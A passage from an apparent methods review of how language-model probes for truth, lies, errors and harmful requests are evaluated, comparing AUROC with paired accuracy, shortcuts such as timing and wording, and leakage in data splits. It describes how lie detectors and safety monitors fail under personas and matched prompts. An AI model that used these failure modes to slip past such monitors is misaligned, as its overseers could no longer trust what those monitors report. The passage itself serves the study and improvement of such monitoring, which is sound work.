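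The study's simplest baseline shows that AUROC can be misleading here. The baseline is a logistic regression on the words of the statement and the passage, without the report. Its AUROC on the main test set was 0.966, higher than that of any of the five large language models tested without extra training. But its patient pair accuracy was 0.5, while theirs ranged from 0.883 to 0.925. When each threshold was set to accept 90% of supported examples, the baseline accepted 65% of a separate set of AI-written statements that contradicted the report, while the language models accepted 23% to 38%.

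Across all 43 verifiers, patient pair accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the share of these contradicted statements that the verifier accepted, compared with −0.70 for AUROC. When a search program chose the passages, most of the unacceptable statements had a passage that didn't support them, which patient pairs don't test. AUROC then had the stronger correlation with the share accepted, at −0.69 compared with −0.17 for patient pair accuracy. Pair accuracy therefore measures only the ability to use whatever differs within the pairs.

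### Shortcuts that survive pairing

Pairing guarantees a result of 0.5 only if the classifier gives both members of each pair the same score. A feature that differs within pairs and tends to occur in true statements can raise both paired accuracy and AUROC, even if it has little to do with what makes those statements true.

The frequency of an attribute is one such feature. In the first section's example, 40 of 100 cities were in China and each of 30 other countries had two. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to statements ending in "China" and 0 to all others. If the dataset builder draws false countries uniformly, the classifier orders about 40 pairs correctly and 2 wrongly, and ties on 58, so its pair accuracy is 0.69. Drawing false countries in proportion to their frequency reduces this to about 0.58, which is still above chance.

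AUROC equals paired accuracy in both cases, as it does for any score that takes only the values 0 and 1 on a fully paired set. For such a score, the wins minus the losses equal the number of true statements that score 1 minus the number of false statements that score 1, regardless of how the statements are paired. Comparing the two measures therefore does not reveal this kind of shortcut.

A stricter design exchanges the attributes of two entities. The true statements "Agadir is in Morocco" and "Quito is in Ecuador" are paired with the false statements "Agadir is in Ecuador" and "Quito is in Morocco". A classifier that always scores Morocco above Ecuador gets the Agadir pair right and the Quito pair wrong. If every pair in the set comes from such an exchange, any score that adds a value for the city to a value for the country has a pair accuracy of exactly 0.5. A classifier can exceed 0.5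 only if it uses information about which country goes with which city.

Using each country equally often in true and false statements doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we add Lima and rotate the countries, so that the false statements put Agadir in Ecuador, Quito in Peru and Lima in Morocco. A classifier that scores statements by country alone, with Morocco above Ecuador and Ecuador above Peru, orders the pairs for Agadir and Quito correctly, for a pair accuracy of 2/3. Its AUROC is 0.5, because the true and false statements have the same three scores. In this case AUROC gives better protection than pair accuracy.

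Plausible wording is harder to remove. It tends to accompany truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones, so researchers can include both kinds and report the results separately. Suppose a measure of plausibility orders 95% of affirmative pairs correctly and 15% of negated ones. On an equal mix, its pair accuracy would be 55%, so it would look like a weak truth classifier, but the separate results would show that it isn't tracking truth.

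Pairing can also leave other differences in wording. Patient pairs have none in the statement or the passage, which are identical word for word. Where the wording has to differ, researchers can train a simple classifier on the words alone and test it on the same pairs.

Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which also found a shortcut based on timing. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it logic problems with the possible answers true, false and unknown, and collected several answers to each. He trained a probe on the activations from the problem and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts in which the model hadn't yet stated an answer.

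In 73 held-out pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both attempts. A combination of token probabilities and problem features scored the correct attempt higher only 52% of the time.

However, incorrect attempts usually stated their answer sooner. Kirin split a larger set of 237 pairs by which attempt answered first. The probe correctly ordered 76% of the 185 pairs in which the incorrect attempt answered first, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. It therefore seems to detect mainly that the model is about to answer quickly, which in these problems often meant answering wrongly.

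Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, and the estimate from the smaller group is very uncertain. Its 95% interval would run from about 38% to 66% even if all 52 pairs were independent. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same text ordered 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, so the activations may contain little information beyond the visible words. The within-problem result was also inconclusive on a second version of the model, where the probe ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly, and on school mathematics problems, where it ordered 53% of 253 correctly.

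Timing may matter in Bulut's data as well. In two of the three problems with a strong early signal, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, and the model answered without much reasoning. A probe that detects this could be useful because it distinguishes attempts at the same problem, but it might miss an error in a long argument.

Researchers can also introduce a timing shortcut by accident. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that makes its prediction a quarter of the way through an agent's attempt. Finding that point requires knowing the attempt's final length, so the checkpoint's position reveals that length. The monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at this checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Pairing attempts at the same task wouldn't prevent this leak, because they can differ in length.

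### When predicting difficulty is useful

A score that detects only how hard a question is can still be useful. Suppose someone has a model's answers to 1,000 different questions and time to check 50. They need to find the answers most likely to be wrong, and a question's difficulty is a good reason to check its answer. Choosing which answers to check depends on comparisons between questions.

In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) ask a model each question six times, keep the most common answer and give it a confidence score. Each question contributes one answer, so the AUROC measures how well the score separates questions the model got right from those it got wrong. It can't show whether the score would help to choose among the six original answers.

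A question's difficulty can also guide how much computation to use on it. Zhou and colleagues first sampled 256 answers to every question and took a majority vote, which was right 78.7% of the time. They then used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of each answer to decide when to stop sampling, drawing more answers to questions where certainty was lower. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy only to 78.4%. Early certainty can guide this decision because it tracks the difficulty of the question, even though it is close to useless for distinguishing answers to the same question.

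Choosing the final answer does require a within-question signal. To choose it, Zhou and colleagues gave more weight in the vote to answers with high certainty over their last 500 tokens, where this signal was stronger. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 79.5%, as expected from a weak signal, and one of the five models did slightly worse.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared how useful the two kinds of information are for agents. They replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. In one test with a budget of 2 million tokens, the agent solved 53 of 500 tasks when it took them in turn, and 162 when tasks were chosen using another model's success rates and the average number of tokens each task used. This comparison somewhat favors the second method, because the token counts came from the agent's own recorded attempts and wouldn't be available for new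 tasks.

They also used a monitor after five turns to stop attempts that seemed likely to fail. Adding it to the method for choosing tasks didn't increase the number solved. With simulated monitors, stopping attempts became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 for a budget of 5 million tokens, or 0.84 for 10 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The required AUROC is high partly because a false alarm wastes the tokens already used on an attempt that would have succeeded. It also varies with the data. On another set of tasks, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

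A high pooled AUROC can therefore justify using a score to choose which questions to check or which tasks to attempt. But if the decision depends only on difficulty, a question-only baseline may be enough. In a test Bulut specified in advance, a baseline that used the problem's text, topic and human difficulty rating, plus which of two models was answering, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85. The test had only 17 held-out problems, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible.

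## What have probing studies with matched pairs found?

Probes can separate true and false statements almost perfectly on data like their training data, but much less well when the wording, task or prompt changes. Most of the figures supporting this are AUROCs. Fewer studies report paired accuracy, which compares each true item with its own false partner. Schwarz's study of harmful and harmless requests compares the two measures most fully. His probes ranked most matched pairs correctly, but at thresholds he set on other data, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests.

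### Early work with pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used pairs to find a truth direction without any labels. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that exactly one of the two texts was correct. They then trained a probe to give the two texts probabilities that were confident and added up to about 1. To answer a question, the method averages the probability that "Yes" is right and the probability that "No" is wrong:

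½ × [p(yes) + 1 − p(no)].

The method of Burns and colleagues averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). This average is above one half exactly when p(yes) is greater than p(no), so the method's accuracy is a paired accuracy. It doesn't show whether one threshold would work for single statements, because the method always has both texts. The probe is trained without labels, so its sign is arbitrary. Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation scored better on each test set, which slightly inflates results on small sets.

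Marks and Tegmark measured ordinary accuracy on single statements and tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish translations almost perfectly. Probes trained on plain statements were less reliable on negated ones, and adding negated statements to the training data improved the results.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used AUROC to repeat the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 1 on new plain statements from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds correctly. Pair accuracy would have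 shown the same failure, because a fully paired set with an AUROC of 0.005 has a pair accuracy of at most 0.1.

To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions from earlier work on negation. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier work had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Conclusions from one layer may therefore not hold a few layers away.

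A probe that scores well on *cities* and transfers well to its negated version, *neg_cities*, can't be relying on simple word associations alone. If a classifier adds up a value for each word and has an AUROC of 0.58 on *cities*, its AUROC on *neg_cities* is 0.42, because inserting "not" into every statement changes all the scores by the same amount and reverses all the labels.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general version of this check. It compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

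share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.7 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.85 recovers half of the headroom between them. Garg reports the raw score instead when the floor is well below chance, as it can be after negation, because the formula stops making sense there. Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their claims, while others held up.

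### Knowledge as ranking within a question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a paired measure as their definition of knowledge. For a question q, they take every combination of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

K(q) = (number of combinations in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of combinations).

They then average K(q) over questions. The result is the average within-question AUROC, except that ties count as losses. A score that gives every answer the same value gets 0 instead of 0.5.

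Gekhman and colleagues give three reasons for comparing answers in this way. First, the result of checking a single generated answer depends on how the question is phrased and how the program picks words from the model's probabilities, so a model can give a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one. Second, one right answer doesn't show full knowledge, which for the location of the Empire State Building should include accepting both "NYC" and "New York City". Third, they wanted to compare what a model expresses with what its activations contain, and K allows this because it works with any score for an answer, from either output probabilities or a probe.

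They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it, and had a language model judge which answers were correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer "True" when asked to check it.

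The probe had a higher K than every external score on all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so an internal K of 0.7 and an external K of 0.5 would be a 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge. Part of the difference may come from training, because they trained the probe on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions and did not train the external scores. A small classifier trained on the output probabilities would be a stricter comparison.

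In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is more surprising if there were many different wrong answers, because a random score would put the correct answer first 1% of the time with 99 wrong answers but 10% of the time with nine.

The paired measure, K, suits choosing among candidate answers, which is the use Gekhman and colleagues test. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. K doesn't measure whether the probe could judge one answer on its own. Neither does the within-problem AUC in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which compares passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

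### New tasks, new wording and false personas

Recent tests of statement probes have mostly used AUROC to measure how far a truth direction generalises. Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements and found that probes trained on plain city statements still worked on negated statements and on statements that joined two facts, but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

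Training a probe on an easier counting task didn't help it much on a harder one. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

Probes also transferred better when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. At layer 25, such an instruction raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simpler kinds of city statement. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without the instruction and scored 0.96 with it.

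An AUROC of 0.57 could mean that the probe no longer distinguishes right counts from wrong ones, or that differences between lists obscure the distinction. Comparing the probe's scores for a right and a wrong count of the same five cities would help to show which. If pair accuracy were high, the activations would still contain the distinction, and the main problem would be that the probe's scores are not comparable across lists.

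In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of statements but kept the facts, by adding typos, negating the statements, rearranging the word order or translating the text into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on the altered statements. Because the probes were also trained on altered text, unfamiliar wording can't explain a fall in AUROC.

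On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a method that simply asks the model all started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three declined as the altered text became less probable under the model. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and it persisted on questions the model answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles the models' training text. Some of the decline could also come from extra variation between statements, since typos damage some statements more than others. Putting the same typo in both members of a pair would reduce this variation.

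von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a true answer that the model gave as an ordinary assistant and a false one that it gave in character. The dataset has 8,916 answers from three models and covers 15 characters.

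In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could get a perfect AUROC by detecting the character's prompt. In the second test, both answers to each question followed the same character prompt, which removed this shortcut. The third test checked whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. Each question came with a formatting instruction, which the correct answer always broke and the incorrect one followed. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

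| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe did worse than its neighbours in the table only when both answers had the same prompt. The low values in the last column resemble the reversal in Jayabahu's game, where the probe was trained on trials in which the true answer was always the prescribed one. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this by adding training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Their probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the characters is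 better evidence that it generalises. On the two other models, it scored at least 0.900 in both tests with characters.

Obedience doesn't explain every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on the obedience test and on two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Each character has about 99 questions with one true and one false answer, so the bounds from the section on disagreement apply. With an average AUROC of 0.976, the average pair accuracy must be at least 0.78. With an average AUROC of 0.328, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81. The "Did you lie?" probe could therefore score below chance on AUROC and still rank the true answer above the false one for most questions.

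### When the false partner can take many forms

Pair accuracy can be misleading. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The study measures pair accuracy without a probe, as the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct text a higher average log probability per token than one sampled incorrect text.

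Suppose a model has no preference for correct solutions and only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 among the possible errors. With two equally likely errors, each gets 0.25, so the correct solution wins every pair. Krestnikov therefore also calculates the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

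A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 0.5 on this measure, however many errors are possible.

For models with 86 million parameters trained with random errors, pair accuracy was 87.4%, but the share was 59.0%. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules that generated the errors from one to two in another experiment, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share stayed at about 48%. He first presented that rise as evidence that models filter out errors that are harder to compress, but has since withdrawn the claim.

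The same problem affects his results for individual entity types. He trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of them, every name, date and number had been replaced with a random one of the same type. Pair accuracy was 79.4% for locations such as mountains and rivers, 77.9% for countries and cities, 66.8% for organisations and 56.3% for events. The location figure comes from only 45 pairs, so its 95% interval extends about 12 percentage points either way, and the event figure comes from only eight pairs.

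Larger samples wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that only reproduced frequencies would win nearly every comparison. Krestnikov gives both reasons for not interpreting the ordering. The pairs also differ in more than one fact, since a typical paragraph had eight replacements. When he instead used one consistent replacement, such as Japan for every mention of France, each paragraph had only one false version. Pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not favor the true version.

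Statement probes face a related difficulty, because a true statement's attribute usually appears with its entity more often than any one false attribute does. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that frequency can be enough to produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of two statements, which were either both correct or both filled with random attributes. Representing whether the first statement is true helps the model predict the second. False statements also cluster to some extent in real text. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent.

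In a simplified version analysed mathematically, a component of the activations is longer for false statements than for true ones, and the difference in squared length is the same for every entity. That component has no entity offsets, so AUROC and pair accuracy would agree. This result assumes that every entity and attribute has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others. Real models represent related names with overlapping vectors, so they could have entity offsets, which make the two measures diverge.

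### Both measures on the same pairs

The studies use the word "accuracy" and even "AUROC" for different comparisons.

| Study | Items | Measure | Comparisons it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes/no questions | Accuracy | The two answers to each question |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Answers to factual questions | K | Correct and incorrect answers to the same question |
| Poulis and colleagues | True and false statements | AUROC | All true-false combinations in a test set |
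| Haller and colleagues | Reworded statements | AUROC | All true-false combinations in a test set |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Answers in character | AUROC | All true-false combinations for one character, averaged over characters |
| Krestnikov | Correct and corrupted text | Pair accuracy | Each text and one corrupted version |
| Schwarz | Harmful and harmless requests | AUROC and pair accuracy | All combinations, and each matched pair |

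*Same Entity, Different Script* uses two units of analysis within one set of results, reporting an entity-level AUROC alongside true-positive and false-positive rates that count every prompt separately.

*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* and Zhou's work on images of construction sites both report AUROC and paired accuracy on the same items, though neither tests truth probes on plain statements. Schwarz's probes don't classify truth either, but his design is informative because it adds thresholds to the two ranking measures.

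For each of five models, Schwarz trained a difference-of-means probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. He used another 100 of each to choose the layer and to set the threshold so that about 95% of harmful requests would score above it. He applied the probe and threshold without changes to two kinds of test. The broad test had 320 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones on various subjects. The main matched test had 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic.

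Schwarz uses pairs because a probe might detect a dangerous topic without detecting the user's intent. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program after an attack shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for a new attack. Pair accuracy tests whether the probe's scores reflect the difference in intent, and the threshold tests whether those scores can be used to classify individual requests.

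| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pair accuracy | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Error after refitting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 100% | 97% | 29% |
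| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 94% | 69% | 23% |

The broad AUROCs are almost perfect, but the requests in that test differ in topic as well as harmfulness. AUROC falls by 0.14 to 0.30 when the topic is matched. The probes still order 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs correctly, so they respond to something besides topic. Under the normal formula, the gap between AUROC and pair accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 between the scores in a pair.

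Most of this ordering is useless at the original thresholds, which neither ranking measure takes into account. The Llama probe flags all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the harmless ones, so it gets both requests right in only one pair. The Qwen 2.5 32B probe correctly leaves 22 harmless requests unflagged but misses four harmful ones, so it gets both right in 18 to 22 pairs, or 26% to 31%.

The thresholds fail partly because the matched harmless requests tend to score higher than ordinary harmless ones. The same thresholds flag at most 1.2% of the 250 harmless requests in the broad test, even though those requests come from XSTest and were designed to look unsafe. A researcher who checked only XSTest would have concluded that the thresholds rarely cause false alarms.

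Schwarz then kept the probes fixed, chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, and tested them on the rest. The last column gives the average of two error rates, the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones flagged. Refitting the thresholds removes between a third and a half of the error, the part caused by the general rise in scores. The remaining error, 23% to 33%, comes from overlap between harmful and harmless scores across different topics, which a single threshold can't correct.

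AUROC predicts this remaining error better than pair accuracy does. Putting the matched AUROCs into the formula for normally distributed scores gives a predicted error between 22% and 35%, close to the actual range. Three probes have the same pair accuracy, 0.929, but their errors range from 23% to 29%. Pair accuracy shows that the probes would do much better if they only had to choose the more harmful of two requests on one topic.

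Schwarz repeated the test on three more collections, with 380 pairs in total. The AUROC was again lower than on the broad test, by 0.17 to 0.34, and the original thresholds flagged 47% to 100% of the harmless requests. He uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for the pattern in which a probe ranks requests well on the broad test, ranks matched requests less well, and still makes errors at its threshold. Three of the five probes met all the statistical criteria he had set for this pattern in advance, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results.

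### Other probes on the same pairs

Different types of probe made different mistakes. Schwarz trained logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the same broad data and set their thresholds in the same way. These probes flagged at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.89, higher than the difference of means on every model, so it ranked requests better even though it missed many more harmful ones at its threshold.

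Better training data helped more. Schwarz fit a difference-of-means probe, with a covariance correction like the one Marks and Tegmark use, on 4,082 other requests he assembled in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. On the three models he tested, the probe ordered all 70 pairs correctly and had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. Its error was still 7% to 9% when he chose the threshold on matched pairs.

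He also set thresholds for this probe and a similar one on held-out requests from the new collection, without using the matched pairs. On those requests, the probes detected 95% of harmful requests and flagged only one of 479 harmless ones. With the same thresholds, they made more errors on the matched pairs, and the kind of error varied between sets. On the 70 pairs, they detected 87% to 97% of harmful requests but flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the three other sets of pairs, they flagged only 5% to 14% of harmless requests but detected only 56% to 91% of harmful ones.

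Training probes on some of the matched pairs gave the best results, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 and errors of 4% to 11% on the remaining pairs. The activations therefore contain information that the original probes did not use and that is enough to separate the two classes with a common threshold. However, a classifier based only on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.955 and an error of 12% when trained on the matched pairs. In a separate analysis of three models, activations had no measurable advantage over features of the text alone.

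When Schwarz trained the word classifier on the broad data instead, its AUROC was 0.976 on the broad test but 0.535 on the pairs. The words that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in general are mostly useless within a topic, but the pairs have their own regular differences in wording, which a classifier can learn from examples.

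## How should paired data be split, and how certain are the scores?

The safest way to split paired data is by entity, so that both statements about Agadir go into the training data or both go into the test data. Confidence intervals should also treat the entity as the unit.

### What a random split does

If a researcher trains a probe on a random 80% of the statements in *cities* and tests it on the rest, about 80% of the test statements will have their partner in the training data. The partner always has the opposite label, so whatever the probe has learned about that particular city pushes the test statement's score in the wrong direction. For example, if only the false statement about Agadir was in the training data, the probe may learn to score Agadir low, and will then score the true statement low too.

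A probe that learned nothing else would give a test statement a score of 1 if its partner in the training data was true, −1 if the partner was false, and 0 if the partner was also in the test data. True test statements would score −1 or 0, and false ones would score 1 or 0. A true statement would never outscore a false one, and they would tie only when both scored 0, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comparisons. The AUROC would be 0.02. Pair accuracy would be 0.5, but it could be calculated only from the cities with both statements in the test data, which are about 4% of the total, or 30 of the 748.

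Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured this effect on a less extreme probe. Each example had two versions, one contradicting the usual answer to a question and one agreeing with it. A logistic-regression probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 0.244 under a random split and 0.56 when Yen kept the two versions of each example together.

An earlier case appears in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a LessWrong post in which Marks (2024) trained probes on 80% of *cities* and *neg_cities* and tested them on the other 20%. As a control, he repeated this on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some probes had accuracies below 50%. A commenter asked how this was possible, since a probe that finds only noise should do no worse than chance.

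Marks suggested that the probes had learned associations with individual words. Every statement in the combined data has a negation with the opposite label, so each country name appears equally often in true and false statements. If "India" appears in more true statements in the training data, it must appear in more false ones in the test data. He concluded that the random split had made the training and test sets dependent, and that this was enough to explain the low accuracies. Accuracies far below 50% did not recur on a different dataset with 10,000 items. This supports his explanation, but the datasets differed in content as well as size, so the change can't be attributed to size alone.

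The commenters proposed sampling both sets with replacement from the full data. This removes the opposite imbalance but lets the same statement appear in both sets. Keeping all four statements about each city in the same set would have been better, because each city and country name would then be balanced between true and false in both sets.

### Leakage that raises the score

Shared entities raise the score when statements about the same entity tend to have the same label. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested error detectors on a benchmark with several questions about each scientist, so a probe can do well by recognising the scientist.

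For Llama, a probe modelled on Aiersilan's had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept together. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.730.) Tong and colleagues propose a method that removes keywords from the question and measures how the answer changes. Its AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. They note that the random and grouped tests also differed in how they divided the data into folds, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

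Training and test data can share something other than the subject of a statement. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) study answers that contain codes for software weaknesses and hacking techniques. An answer counts as wrong if it includes a code that doesn't exist. The researchers keep answers to the same prompt together, but the same code can appear in both training and test data. For one model, a classifier that used only the codes had an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues therefore say that they can't use their data to estimate how well the classifier would do on codes it hasn't encountered.

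A check in the splitting code can catch these problems. Kirin added one after finding that random splits had inflated results in earlier work on the same model.

### What else should be unseen

Checking for overlap between training and test sets helps only if the check covers whatever determines the label. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset whose creators held out whole families of examples. No text or family appeared in both sets, but all 114,321 test examples contained a phrase that also appeared in training, and that phrase determined the label. The dataset's records listed this overlap from the start, but nobody had read that line.

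In *cities*, the country poses the corresponding risk. Splitting by entity tests whether a probe works on new cities in familiar countries. To claim that it works on new countries, the researcher must hold out countries too. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of related words. It divides the vocabulary into training and test words, counting "leg" and "legs" as the same word, and drops any pair with one word in each set. *FactNet* (2026), a large collection of facts, likewise discards test items that refer to facts in more than one part of the split.

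Dropping items that straddle the split can leave very few true-false pairs for testing, because each pair involves a city, its true country and a false country. If each of the three independently has an 80% chance of going into training, all three are on the same side for 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of pairs. Only 0.8% of pairs are entirely in the test set, which is about six of the 748 cities. It is better to divide the countries first, put each city on the same side as its true country, and then draw its false country from that side.

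The same false partner can also appear in both the training and test sets, even when the two look separate. *Same Entity, Different Script* tests whether two names refer to the same person. It divides the people under test between training, validation and test sets, but draws the wrong names from a pool that all three share.

Templates matter for the same reason. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses one hand-written template for each of 37 relations, so a test on new relations is also a test on new templates. But testing on unseen entities doesn't remove cues that work for every entity. On the paper's statements about people's given names, a classifier that read one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling alone.

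### Choosing the layer

Once the data are split, the researcher trains a probe at each candidate layer, uses validation data to choose the layer and fix the sign, and scores the test set once. Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the result. Suppose none of 21 layers contains information about truth, and the test has 100 true and 100 false independent statements. Each AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the layers' results were independent, the highest AUROC would average about 0.58. In real models, neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation is usually smaller.

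Leakage between training and validation data can also lead to choosing the wrong layer. A layer that encodes the city strongly and truth weakly may score very low, as layer 8 did in Yen's random split.

Even a clean validation set can lead to the wrong choice of layer if it differs from the test data. Yen applied the probes to a new task, in which a model rewrote biographies containing an altered year. The probes had to separate claims that restored the original year from claims that copied the altered one. Layer 20 had a higher validation accuracy on the original data than layer 28 (0.88 versus 0.82) but a much lower AUROC on the new task (0.63 versus 0.98). Researchers who want to claim that a probe transfers can't use labels from the new task to pick the layer, so they have to accept this risk. Another option is to fix the layer before looking at any results. Li and colleagues used the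 layer 70% of the way through each model.

Small datasets may not have enough items for a separate validation set. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 items and 8,192 activations for each, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly whether or not the activations contained any signal. The paper therefore used nested cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the items for testing, splits the rest again to choose the probe's settings, and repeats until every item has been tested.

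The same study then shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the whole procedure each time to measure its accuracy without any signal. With paired data, the shuffle should keep or swap the two labels within each pair with equal probability, because shuffling labels across the whole set would create pairs with two statements labeled true.

### Combining scores from different folds

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and trains a separate probe to score each one. Researchers sometimes pool the scores from all folds and calculate a single AUROC. The pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

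For example, suppose the probe for the first fold scores its true statement 2 and its false statement 1, and the probe for the second fold scores its true statement 4 and its false statement 3. AUROC is 1 in each fold. When the scores are pooled, AUROC falls to 0.75 because the true statement from the first fold scores lower than the false statement from the second. Pair accuracy is still 1 because it only compares the two statements within each pair, which were scored by the same probe.

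Pooling can also give an uninformative classifier an AUROC below chance. If a researcher holds out one statement at a time and scores it by the proportion of true statements among the rest, the pooled AUROC is 0. Bulut's difficulty score ranked incorrect attempts above correct ones at the same problem for the same reason. Holding out both members of each pair together makes all the scores equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

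The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC within each fold and average the results. Paired accuracy doesn't require this adjustment as long as both members of each pair are in the same fold, which an entity-grouped split ensures.

Repeating cross-validation with different random folds, as Tong and colleagues do three times, reduces the effect of any one split. It doesn't add entities, so the repeated results should not count as additional test data.

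### Why the usual AUROC interval doesn't fit pairs

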